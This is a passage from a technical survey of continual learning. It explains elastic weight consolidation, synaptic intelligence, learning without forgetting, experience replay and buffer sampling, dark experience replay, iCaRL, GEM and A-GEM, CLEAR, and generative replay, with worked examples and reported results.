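Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC for two tasks. For a third, they suggested keeping a separate penalty for each old task, anchored at the weights reached after training on it. Huszár showed that this counts the first task's data twice.

A one-weight example shows the problem with keeping a separate penalty for each task. Let tasks A, B and C have optima at 0, 1 and 1, with equal curvature and $\lambda=1$. Joint training would settle at the average, 0.67. The weight is 0 after A and 0.5 after B. Separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 then leave it at 0.5 after C, too close to A's optimum, because the 0.5 anchor already reflects A and the penalty at 0 counts A again. The correct recursion uses a single penalty anchored at the latest weight, 0.5, with the sum of the two old stiffnesses, and ends at 0.67, the same as joint training. It also needs only one set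 of anchor weights and one running total of importances for any number of tasks. Separate penalties need a new set of each for every task, which undercuts the argument that these methods use fixed memory.

The DeepMind team replied in 2018 with a note entitled "The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid" (cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, 2022). Huszár had already allowed for that kind of defence, noting that if researchers tune $\lambda$ for each task, a larger value for later tasks can offset the bias, and experiments may never reveal it. This is a fair defence of the results, but the single penalty is better justified and uses fewer computing resources, and van de Ven used it in the 2025 comparison.

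Even with correct bookkeeping, the total stiffness keeps growing. After nine old tasks of equal curvature, the single spring is nine times as stiff as the new task's pull, and a weight whose new optimum is 1 away moves by only 0.1. This matches the bottom row of the first worked example, although $\lambda$ has not changed. The compromise is correct if all ten tasks matter equally, but a network with no spare weights learns each new task less well than the last. A variant called online EWC deliberately gives up some protection of the oldest tasks by multiplying old importances by a decay factor.

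*Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves part of the network outside the penalty. Its method, AdaLL, gives each task a small extra module (an adapter) between the shared layers and the task's head. EWC or LwF restrains the shared layers while the adapters train freely. The paper describes this as effectively eliminating the stability–plasticity dilemma. That claim goes too far, because the network grows with every task and the main tests are task-incremental, where using a separate network for each task would also eliminate forgetting.

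SI uses a single anchor from the start, although Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that their justification for the penalty holds only for two tasks and rely on experiments for longer sequences. LwF accumulates errors differently, because Li and Hoiem use the current network to record the old outputs before each new task. By the fourth task, the targets for the first come from a network that has since trained on two others. When they added tasks one after another, LwF's performance on the oldest task fell behind that of joint training.

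### Overestimated importance

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the gradient computed during training, which is a noisy estimate from a small batch of examples. If this estimate is $g+n$, where the noise $n$ averages zero, plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the weight by $-\eta(g+n)$, and SI's running sum grows by $\eta(g+n)^2$. On average, that is $\eta g^2$ plus $\eta$ times the variance of the noise. The noise term is always positive, so the sum keeps growing even after the weight has reached its optimum and stopped reducing the loss.

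Zenke and colleagues recognised that noise makes SI overestimate importance, so they chose $c$ below 1, using 0.1 for the shuffled digits. This corrects the overall size of the penalty, but noise inflates some weights' importance more than others', and $c$ shrinks them all by the same factor.

Noise may even account for most of what SI measures. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) cites a finding by Frederik Benzing that SI's importances are closely related to the square root of the Fisher information. A likely reason is that Zenke and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If noise dominates, a weight's share at each step is roughly its squared gradient divided by its typical gradient size. This is roughly the typical size itself, which is the square root of a Fisher-like quantity. The ranking of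 the weights would stay the same, but a weight with 100 times the Fisher value would get only 10 times the protection. This would explain why SI and EWC perform so similarly on the shuffled digits, though for a different reason from the one the path integral suggests.

### When the new data look unlike the old

LwF avoids errors in importance values because it doesn't use any, but its reliance on the new data is a weakness. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* notes that the penalty depends on the data and that the method computes it using only the current task's data. Matching the recorded outputs therefore protects features that the new images share with the old ones, but not features that the new images never activate.

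Li and Hoiem used learning without forgetting (LwF) to teach handwritten digits to a network trained on ImageNet, a test on which they expected it to do badly. The original network's ImageNet accuracy was about 57%.

| New task | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning | After LwF | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 55.3% | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Bird species | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
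| Handwritten digits | 47.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% |

Joint training lost almost nothing when it added the digits, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. LwF lost about seven points because it records the old network's outputs on the new images, and a network trained on photographs produces little useful output for handwritten digits.

A concurrent paper on A-LTM, a method nearly identical to LwF, concluded that keeping the old data is necessary, contrary to Li and Hoiem. Its experiments started from small datasets and added large ones. Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to this choice of tasks, and partly to their own warm-up. Both results can be right, because a large, varied first dataset followed by a small, similar one is about the easiest case for distillation on new data. Van de Ven and colleagues similarly note that LwF tends to work when all the tasks consist of,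 for example, natural photographs, but that in general nothing guarantees that current inputs can substitute for old ones.

The weight penalties do not depend on similar inputs in this way, since they estimate each weight's importance from the old task. They have a different weakness in class-incremental learning, where a penalty can preserve what the network learned about 1s but supplies no examples of 1s to compare with a later task's 7s. Van de Ven and colleagues report that networks trained with weight penalties often have difficulty learning the boundaries between classes from different tasks.

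### Joining the penalty to replay

In *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026) explain geometrically when EWC fails. They treat the penalty as defining a trust region around each old optimum, within which the old task's loss stays low. Training on a new task then means finding a good solution where all the old regions overlap. If the new optimum lies far outside that overlap, the penalty can only trade one task against another, as in the one-weight example. A solution that serves every task may exist elsewhere, but the penalty only pulls the weights towards their old values and doesn't indicate where that solution is.

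Examples of the old tasks do give one. Generative replay trains on artificial old examples that a generative model produces, and its gradients point towards weights that work for old and new tasks together. The artificial examples are imperfect, however, and small errors can accumulate until the network has drifted a long way from the old optima. The combined method uses both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}$$

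Replay steers the network towards a shared solution, and the penalty limits the drift.

Wang, Gupta and MacLellan apply elastic weight consolidation to diffusion models, which generate images or robot actions by removing noise step by step. A diagonal Fisher matrix can be nearly uninformative for these models because much of the curvature lies off the diagonal. But in the later noise steps, the gradients of individual examples point in almost the same direction, so a single vector captures most of the full matrix, including the interactions between weights. Using this vector avoids much of the error of the diagonal approximation with little overhead, but only in models whose gradients align this way.

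On one sequence of image-generation tasks and one of robot-control tasks, the combination beat both EWC alone and replay alone on final performance and retention. It also regained its earlier performance on old tasks in fewer training steps. The paper explains this quick recovery by showing that the combined update points in the same direction as a step of meta-learning, which trains a network to be a good starting point for fast adaptation. The derivation assumes that the network stays close to each old optimum. The penalty makes this assumption more plausible, but it becomes harder to satisfy as dissimilar tasks accumulate.

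## Storing old examples: experience replay

Experience replay brings old tasks back into the training loss by storing a limited sample of real old examples, called the buffer, and mixing them into the training on each new task. This is simpler than generating imitations of old examples, as the combined method above does. The idea dates from the 1990s, and *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* traces it to Ratcliff and to Robins. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a review of methods that learn from a stream of data, lists it among the most widely adopted techniques, with 20 approaches that use it.

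### The case for seeing old data again

A stored example lets the network compute part of the actual old loss, however far its weights have moved from the old optimum. A weight penalty approximates that loss only near the optimum.

The two-weight model of forgetting shows how replay differs from a diagonal penalty. Training on task A left the weights at (.5, .5), task B required $w_1=0$, and no diagonal penalty led to the shared solution (0, 1). If we store task A's one example, the input (1, 1) with output 1, and train on it together with task B, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\tfrac12w_1^2$, and its only minimum is (0, 1). Replay reaches the shared solution here because the stored example is all of task A's data. Real tasks have thousands of examples, so the case for replay depends on how few of them need to be stored.

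In class-incremental learning, the buffer also supplies examples of old classes, which a regularisation penalty cannot do, so the network can learn directly to distinguish old classes from new ones.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) cites a theoretical result that an optimal continual learner generally has to solve NP-hard problems (which have no known fast general solution) and needs perfect memory. In *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning*, Bagus and Gepperth (2021) use the same result to support replay, since replay comes closest to that ideal. But the result concerns optimal learners, so it gives no reason to expect that 50 examples per task will be enough.

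The practical argument for replay is that it approximates retraining from scratch on all the data, which is known to work. Van de Ven and colleagues note that companies tend to retrain this way every so often, despite the expense. Replay tries to get most of the benefit from a small sample of the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the loss includes some old data. Even with old data in the loss, forgetting depended on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates.

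### One training step

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, use a version with almost nothing to tune:

1. Take a batch of 10 examples from the new task.
2. Draw 10 examples at random from the buffer.
3. Take one gradient step on all 20.
4. Update the buffer with the new examples.

In general, with a new batch $B$ and a memory batch $B_\mathcal{M}$, the loss is

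$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|B_\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_\mathcal{M}}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example and $\beta$ sets how much the old examples count. Stacking two batches of 10 amounts to $\beta=1$.

The replay ratio, the amount of old data used per new example, matters as much as the size of the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 500 examples and the new task has 10,000. If each batch is half old and half new, one pass over the task draws 10,000 times from the buffer, so each stored example is used about 20 times. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) instead adds the buffer to the new dataset and samples uniformly from the combined set. Old examples then make up 4.8% of the training data, and each is used about once per pass.

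A higher replay ratio needs more computation. If the batch size stays the same and a fraction $\rho$ of each batch is old data, covering the new data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps as without replay, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) points out. That is 1.05 times as many at 4.8% and twice as many at 50%.

### Which examples stay in the buffer

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream and does not require the stream's length or task boundaries in advance. The first $M$ examples fill the buffer's $M$ slots. For each later example, number $n$ in the stream, the algorithm draws a whole number from 1 to $n$ uniformly at random. If the number is $M$ or less, the new example overwrites that slot. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it.

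After $n$ examples, each one is in the buffer with probability $M/n$. The proof takes one step of induction. Suppose the claim holds after $n$ examples. The next one enters with probability $M/(n+1)$, as required. An example already in the buffer loses its place only if the draw hits its own slot, which has probability $1/(n+1)$, so its chance of being there afterwards is

$$\frac{M}{n}\times\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{M}{n+1}$$

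With 500 slots and ten tasks of 10,000 examples, the buffer develops as follows.

| Tasks seen | Chance that a given example is stored | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 500 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 5 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 50 |

The actual number of stored examples from any one task varies, but at the end it will usually be between about 37 and 63. A first-in-first-out buffer, which always discards its oldest example, would contain 500 examples from the tenth task and none from the other nine.

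Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being kept, but it can still lose a whole class. With an average of one slot per class, a given class has about a 37% chance of having no examples in the buffer. This is probably why reservoir sampling did poorly in the smallest buffers that Chaudhry and colleagues tried. A "ring buffer", which gives every class an equal number of slots and keeps its latest examples, did better there, but slots reserved for future classes stay empty early on. A hybrid that starts with reservoir sampling and switches to a ring buffer when some class is down to its last example did at least about as well as either.

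### Why a few memorised examples hold an old task in place

In 2017, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected training directly on the buffer on the grounds that the network would overfit, memorising the stored examples without keeping the general skill. Experiments with tiny memories in 2019 showed that the network does memorise the stored examples, but that replay still helps.

The main tests were task-incremental, with one pass over the data. On 17 tasks of five classes each from CIFAR-100, sequential fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of 40.6% and elastic weight consolidation with 41.2%. Replay with a ring buffer of one image per class, 85 images in all, reached 56.2%. Replay with reservoir sampling and 13 images per class reached 68.5%, about the same as joint training.

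To find out why, Chaudhry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by one angle, stored one example of each digit, and then trained on digits rotated by another angle. Accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 40% when the network trained only on the ten stored digits, so overfitting was as harmful as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had expected. Training on both the stored digits and the new task gave better first-task accuracy than training on the new task alone, even though the network fitted the ten digits perfectly.

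Chaudhry and colleagues conclude that the new task's data regularises learning on the old one. The network can't fit ten images arbitrarily if it must also classify thousands of similar ones correctly. If so, the benefit should shrink as the tasks become less alike, and it did. When the second task rotated the digits so far that an upside-down 2 looked like a 5, training on both sets gave 30% accuracy on the first task, compared with 40% from the ten digits alone.

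Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, give a complementary explanation. Training on a new task starts from weights that already solve the old one, so the stored examples only have to keep the weights in the region where the old task's loss is low. Verwimp and colleagues plotted the path of the weights and found that they first moved towards the new task's optimum, then changed direction when the loss on the stored examples began to rise. The weights ended in the low-loss region where they had started, and so did those from runs with different random buffers.

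A comparison by Bagus and Gepperth fits this account. One of their replay methods reached 93% on five-task split MNIST at its best setting, while a fresh network trained only on that method's buffer reached 57%. The buffer held too little data to teach the digits well, but enough to prevent most of the forgetting.

The gain is sometimes smaller. In tests by Verwimp and colleagues, replay with 50 to 100 stored examples per task beat fine-tuning by 60 points of average accuracy on split MNIST, but by only 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on a harder set of photographs.

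### Storing old outputs: dark experience replay

Learning without forgetting records the old network's outputs on new images, which tells the network little when those images look nothing like the old ones. Dark experience replay (DER) records the outputs on the old images themselves. Each slot holds an example $x$ and the logits $z$ that the network gave for it when the example entered the buffer. Training then minimises

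$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[\lVert z-h_\theta(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's current logits for the same example. A label gives only the right answer, while the logits also contain how the network ranked the wrong ones, so each stored image constrains the network more tightly. For a ten-class problem the extra storage is ten numbers beside the 3,072 of a small colour image.

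Because the buffer fills during training, some logits come from a network that had not finished learning the task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* found that this generally does no harm, but the recorded logits can be biased towards older classes after a sudden change of task. DER++ therefore also stores the label and adds the ordinary loss on it, weighted by $\beta$. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5 worked reliably.

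The advantage over plain replay is greatest when the buffer is small. These are final average accuracies on class-incremental CIFAR-10, where joint training reached 92.2%:

| Buffer size | Plain replay | DER++ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.8% | 64.9% |
| 500 | 57.7% | 72.7% |
| 5,120 | 82.5% | 85.2% |

The result has held up in language models, though with a smaller margin. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, matching the old outputs on replayed text led to the least forgetting, and ordinary training on the same text was only slightly behind. However, matching old outputs can also preserve the network's old mistakes. *Improvements of Dark Experience Replay and Reservoir Sampling* (2025) revises both parts of the method to better balance keeping old skills and learning new ones.

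### Choosing typical examples: iCaRL

*iCaRL* (Rebuffi et al., 2016) is designed for class-incremental learning. It divides its buffer of $K$ slots equally among the $t$ classes seen so far, so each class gets $K/t$ slots. A buffer of 500 slots therefore holds 50 images per class after ten classes and 5 after a hundred.

The stored images, called exemplars, are chosen so that their average stays close to the average of the whole class. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the network's internal features for image $x$ and $\mu$ the mean feature vector of the class. Exemplar number $k$ is

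$$p_k = \arg\min_x \left\lVert \mu - \frac1k\Big[\varphi(x)+\sum_{j<k}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\right\rVert$$

iCaRL first picks the image nearest the mean, then picks each later exemplar to correct the error left by those before it. The exemplars therefore form a list in order of importance. When slots are needed for new classes, iCaRL deletes exemplars from the end of each old class's list, which doesn't require the original data.

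iCaRL trains with the ordinary loss plus distillation, so that the network keeps its earlier scores for the old classes. It assigns a new image to the class whose exemplars' average features are closest to the image's own. It doesn't use the output layer for this because that layer's weights for an old class go out of date whenever the features change, while the averages can be recomputed from the stored images.

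Choosing typical images seems to matter less than giving each class an equal share of the memory. In the tiny-memory experiments, storing the images nearest the class mean gave 56.6% on CIFAR with one image per class, against 56.2% for a ring buffer. With 13 images per class it gave 62.7%, against 68.5% for reservoir sampling, probably because images near the mean resemble each other and leave out the unusual ones. This selection rule is only one part of iCaRL. It needs all the data for a class at once, so it doesn't suit a continuous stream.

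### Using memory as a constraint: GEM and A-GEM

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses the buffer to constrain updates instead of training on it. At each step, GEM computes the gradient $g$ for the new task and a gradient $g_k$ for the stored examples of each old task $k$. If the dot product of $g$ with every $g_k$ is at least zero, the step should not raise the loss on any old task, so GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with the closest vector that satisfies all the constraints. The constraints still allow old losses to fall, so learning later tasks can improve performance on earlier ones. On the 20 rotated-digit tasks where fine-tuning ended at an accuracy of 0.53, GEM reached 0.86, with a backward transfer of +0.05.

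Finding the closest vector means solving a small optimisation problem at every step, and computing a gradient for every old task. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with one. Averaged GEM draws a random batch from the whole buffer, computes its gradient $g_{ref}$, and corrects $g$ if the dot product of the two is negative:

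$$\tilde g = g - c\,g_{ref}, \qquad c = \frac{g\cdot g_{ref}}{\lVert g_{ref}\rVert^2}$$

However, A-GEM gives weaker protection than GEM. GEM protects each old task separately, while A-GEM protects only their average performance, so one task can get worse if another improves.

A small example shows how A-GEM differs from replay. Let $g=(1,0)$ and $g_{ref}=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so a plain step on the new task would raise the old loss. A-GEM's corrected gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which to first order leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new one at half the original rate. Replay averages the two gradients and gets (0, 0.5), which lowers the old loss but makes no progress on the new task. Once the network fits the stored examples well, $g_{ref}$ shrinks towards zero and the replay update follows the new task's gradient almost entirely. A-GEM's correction depends only on the direction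 of $g_{ref}$, so it doesn't shrink as $g_{ref}$ does.

The experiments mostly favour replay. A-GEM's accuracy on its stored examples stayed below 100% even after 1,000 new samples, and Chaudhry and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it underfits and misses the benefit of training on the buffer. The gap is widest in class-incremental learning. When *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* increased the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images on CIFAR-10, GEM's accuracy stayed at about 25% while plain replay's rose from 45% to 82%. GEM improved with more memory in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's task-incremental tests, from 0.487 to 0.654 over the same range of buffer sizes. Evidently, preventing old losses from rising doesn't teach a network to distinguish classes that it has never been trained to tell apart.

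### CLEAR: replay in reinforcement learning

Replay is less straightforward in reinforcement learning because the training data depends on the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action. Old experience comes from an old policy, so training on it as if the current policy had produced it gives biased results.

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), which trains on batches that are half new experience from the current policy, for plasticity, and half replayed experience, for stability. Because the replayed experience came from earlier policies, CLEAR corrects for the mismatch with an existing method called V-Trace, which weights each replayed step by how likely the current policy is to take the recorded action, relative to the policy that originally took it, up to a cap.

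CLEAR also stores the old policy's action probabilities and value estimates, and penalises the agent for deviating from them on replayed experience. This "behavioural cloning" applies the idea behind dark experience replay to actions.

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a 3D environment, one at a time in a repeating cycle. The scores are average reward over all of training.

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
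|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| In sequence, no protection | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR with replay only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

CLEAR performed nearly as well as the agents that never had to learn in sequence. The last row shows why CLEAR needs new experience, and Rolnick and colleagues confirmed this by inserting a fourth task at different points in the cycle. Agents trained on the even mixture of new and replayed experience learned the task equally well whenever it appeared, while agents trained only on replay learned it worse the later it appeared, because it made up a smaller share of the buffer.

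CLEAR was compared with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Progress & Compress, a method that builds on EWC, on a sequence of Atari games. The network and settings came from an earlier paper on Progress & Compress, and in this test CLEAR used 75% new experience and 25% replay. It scored significantly higher than EWC and slightly higher than Progress & Compress, although both of those methods used information about when the game changed and CLEAR did not.

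This is good evidence that replay can protect an agent better than a weight penalty, but the two methods did not have equal memory. CLEAR's buffer normally held half the experience the agent had trained on, whereas EWC stores a few numbers per weight. Quickly relearning what was lost also raises an agent's cumulative score, which is why even the unprotected agent beat EWC on some games.

A much smaller buffer might have done nearly as well. In a separate experiment of 900 million frames, buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames gave almost the same results. A buffer of 5 million, about 0.6% of the total and close to the 0.5% in the arithmetic above, led to only slightly more forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues still recommend methods that protect the weights where storing experience is infeasible.

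### Privacy, storage and overfitting

Privacy is the most serious objection to experience replay. Bagus and Gepperth warn that storing raw samples may be unacceptable when the data is medical or personal. A smaller buffer reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it, and where the law or a contract requires the deletion of old data, the buffer can't keep any of it.

Replay can reduce forgetting even without the original data. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continued pretraining (further training of a language model on new text), also tested substitute data and found that it still reduced forgetting substantially. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, replaying text that the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. Both methods replace the stored examples with similar data, so these results don't defend experience replay itself.

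The storage objection is weaker, because a buffer of fixed size doesn't grow with the number of tasks. A buffer of 500 small colour images takes about 1.5 megabytes. The CIFAR network in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests had 1.1 million weights, and EWC's two extra numbers per weight would take about 8.9 megabytes. With large images or long videos, the buffer can take more space than EWC's extra numbers. A fixed buffer also holds fewer examples of each task as tasks accumulate. After 100 tasks, 500 slots shared equally hold five examples per task.

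Replay usually helps on balance, but the network can overfit to the buffer. Verwimp and colleagues found that training pushed the weights to the edge of the old task's low-loss region, where loss is still low on the stored examples but has risen on unseen examples of the same task. A simple change that kept the weights away from that edge gave promising results. Bagus and Gepperth found that replaying the buffer more often helped up to a point, after which the network generalised less well. They also note that replay trains unevenly, because it repeats examples from early tasks more often than those from late ones.

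### Better samples

A small buffer can misrepresent the old task if its examples are poorly chosen. Bagus and Gepperth found that the choice of examples mattered more as the buffer shrank. *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) criticises reservoir sampling because it can discard informative examples by chance. The paper favours methods that reserve a fixed number of well-chosen examples per class, but notes that these usually need up to 100 per class to stay competitive. It proposes storing a few prototypes instead.

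Recent work has looked for better ways to choose which examples to store. *CARES* (2026) divides the buffer about equally among classes and picks examples that cover each class well. It measures similarity with a separate network that never changes, so the selection doesn't shift as the main model learns. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (Yanowsky and Weinshall, 2026) combines features learned from labels with features learned without them, because the latter capture differences that the labels miss. Its gains were largest with the smallest buffers.

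*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a 10% share of replayed data was enough to keep a substantial amount of a language model's original knowledge. Coverage also seems to matter, because of two strategies that replayed similar amounts of text, the one that covered a wider range of facts led to noticeably less forgetting.

In the *SuRe* (2025) experiments, the amount of replay affected accuracy more than the choice of examples. The method keeps the most surprising sequences, meaning those the model predicts worst. With a buffer of 300 and random selection, reducing replay from one old sequence per two new ones to one per sixteen lowered final accuracy from 71.0% to 66.3%. At each replay ratio, choosing surprising sequences instead of random ones added between 0.7 and 1.7 points when the buffer was updated after training.

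### When to replay, and how much

Most of the methods above replay at a constant rate, which can waste computation on examples the network still remembers. *When to Review* (2026) applies spaced repetition, a human study technique in which a flashcard comes back sooner if the learner found it hard. The method keeps a review record for each example, old or new, and schedules the easily forgotten ones more often.

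Other methods adjust the overall amount of replay. *Replay on Demand* monitors how far the loss on old data has risen above the original model's loss, and sets the share of replay accordingly. *FOREVER* (2026) instead uses the speed at which the weights are changing. When they change quickly, it strengthens a penalty that pulls every weight towards its value at the end of the previous task. This penalty treats all weights alike, so it has the same weakness as the uniform penalty in the two-weight example, though the replayed examples can partly compensate.

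*Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), on outlining the heart in ultrasound images, uses the most direct signal, which is how far accuracy on earlier tasks has fallen from its best level. The method measures this after each epoch (one pass over the data) and gives replay more weight in the next epoch if the fall is large. A cap prevents replay from overwhelming the new task. The method needs held-out examples of every old task in addition to the buffer, so it uses more memory than the buffer size suggests.

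*Replay on Demand* measures forgetting on the replay data instead of a separate test set, so it can detect only forgetting that shows up on that data. If the buffer contains no examples of a skill, the measured loss can stay flat while the model loses that skill.

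## Generating old examples: generative replay

When an organisation has to delete its old data, it can no longer keep a buffer for experience replay. Generative replay instead uses samples from a model that was trained to produce similar data while the originals were available.

### The case for imitating old data

A generator of fixed size can produce as many samples as training needs, while a buffer of 500 images can only repeat the same 500. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), a study of forged-face detection, found that the detector kept improving as the number of generated images rose. When the numbers were equal, the generated images were also more varied than stored ones on all three measures of diversity.

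Like a buffer, a generator supplies the examples of old classes that class-incremental learning needs. In the split MNIST tests in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020), generative replay was the only method that learned all ten digits without stored data.

Generative replay passes old knowledge to the new network only as inputs and outputs, so the new network can have a different architecture from the old one. This isn't possible with elastic weight consolidation.

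Deleting a patient's scan protects the patient's privacy only if the generator has not memorised it, because the generator could otherwise reproduce the scan.

### The generator and the solver

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, pair a generator, which turns random noise into imitation inputs, with a solver, which does the actual task. On the first task both train on real data. On each later task $i$, training proceeds as follows:

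1. Keep a frozen copy of the old generator and the old solver.
2. Feed random noise to the old generator to get imitation inputs $x'$.
3. Run each $x'$ through the old solver and take its output as the label.
4. Train the new generator on a mixture of the new task's real inputs and the imitations, so that it learns to produce both.
5. Train the new solver on the same mixture, using the real labels for real inputs and the old solver's labels for imitations.
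6. Discard the task's data and the old pair.

The solver's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell(S(x;\theta_i),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[\ell(S(x';\theta_i),S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

where $D_i$ is the new task's data, $G_{i-1}$ the old generator, $S(x;\theta)$ the solver's output with weights $\theta$, and $r$ the share of the loss that goes to the new task. Shin and colleagues let $r$ depend on how much the new task matters relative to the old ones. A common later choice is $r=1/i$, which gives every task equal weight. During the fifth task, the new data then count for one fifth of the loss and the four old tasks for the rest.

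Generative replay differs from joint training only in the second term. The two would be equivalent if the generator reproduced the old inputs perfectly and the old solver labelled them correctly, so the performance of generative replay depends mainly on the quality of its generator.

### The 2017 results

The generator was a GAN (generative adversarial network), in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The two improve by competing. Shin and colleagues used a more stable variant, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. They compared generative replay with "exact replay", which reuses the real old inputs, and with replay of random noise.

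On MNIST with shuffled pixels, generative replay kept almost full accuracy on old tasks, while replaying noise gave no protection. On class-incremental split MNIST, generative replay came close to exact replay. Noise failed there too, even though its labels preserved the right balance between old and new classes, so the replayed inputs have to resemble the real ones. When the solver learned MNIST digits and then photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), or the reverse, generative replay preserved accuracy on the first set as well as exact replay did. The solver did slightly better on the new set without replay, which suggests that replay reduces plasticity a little.

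In another test, each new generator and solver started from scratch and learned MNIST only from the previous pair's output. The first solver, trained on real digits, reached 98.81% accuracy, and the fifth reached 98.56%. MNIST is easy to imitate, however. Performance fell somewhat when Shin and colleagues ran the class-incremental test on house numbers, and they described the method's dependence on the generator's quality as a defect.

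### How errors compound

Every generator after the first learns the old tasks from its predecessor's samples. Suppose that 97% of the correct samples remain correct examples of their class each time they are passed on, and that the rest are never corrected. When the solver trains on its tenth task, the replayed samples are as follows.

| Replayed task | Generators in the chain | Share still correct |
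|---|---|---|
| Task 9 | 1 | 97% |
| Task 5 | 5 | 86% |
| Task 1 | 9 | 76% |

A stored image, by contrast, is the same after a hundred tasks as on the day it entered the buffer.

The 97% is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the data. The MNIST chain above lost about 0.06% of its accuracy per handover, which would come to about 0.6% after nine. A few random wrong labels also do a classifier little harm. But errors can compound, because a generator that produces slightly too few examples of one kind leaves its successor fewer to learn from, and the successor then produces even fewer.

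Dzemidovich and Gepperth (2022), in *An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a network has nothing new to learn. Their networks learned all ten digits, then trained on the digit 1 again as if it were a new task. The generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress each input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. It generates new examples by applying the rebuilding step to random numbers. Accuracy on the ten digits was 94.6% after one repeat, 85.6% after two and 80.8% after three. Handovers from one generator to the next probably account for most of the drop, although an excess of 1s in the training mixture may have contributed.

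Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, studied repeated generation without new tasks. They trained GANs and diffusion models on a complete set of flower photographs, then repeatedly retrained each model on only its own samples. The samples drifted away from the real photographs, and classifiers trained on them became worse at recognising real flowers. A generator trained to make its data probable gives almost no probability to kinds of image missing from those data, so once a kind of flower drops out of the samples, no later generator can recover it. In continual learning, each task adds fresh data, but those data do not restore the old tasks, which are therefore vulnerable to much the same loss.

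Errors can also build up inside a single sample. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) trains robots with a model that generates both observations and actions, so it can generate its own demonstrations of old tasks to replay. The model builds each stretch of a demonstration on observations it has already generated, and the paper identifies the decline in their quality over long demonstrations as the main bottleneck. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), generated demonstrations preserved old tasks more reliably than a buffer of one real demonstration, but buffers of 20 or more did better. Most of the remaining gap was in a few early tasks, and success on the first task kept falling as more tasks arrived.

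### Softer labels and balanced classes

Some bad samples do damage mainly through their labels. If the generator produces an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, labelling it a 4 teaches the new solver a mistake. Distillation, as in learning without forgetting, would label it with probabilities, perhaps 55% for 4 and 40% for 9. Van de Ven and colleagues expected these soft labels to matter most when the samples are poor, and their 2020 method uses them.

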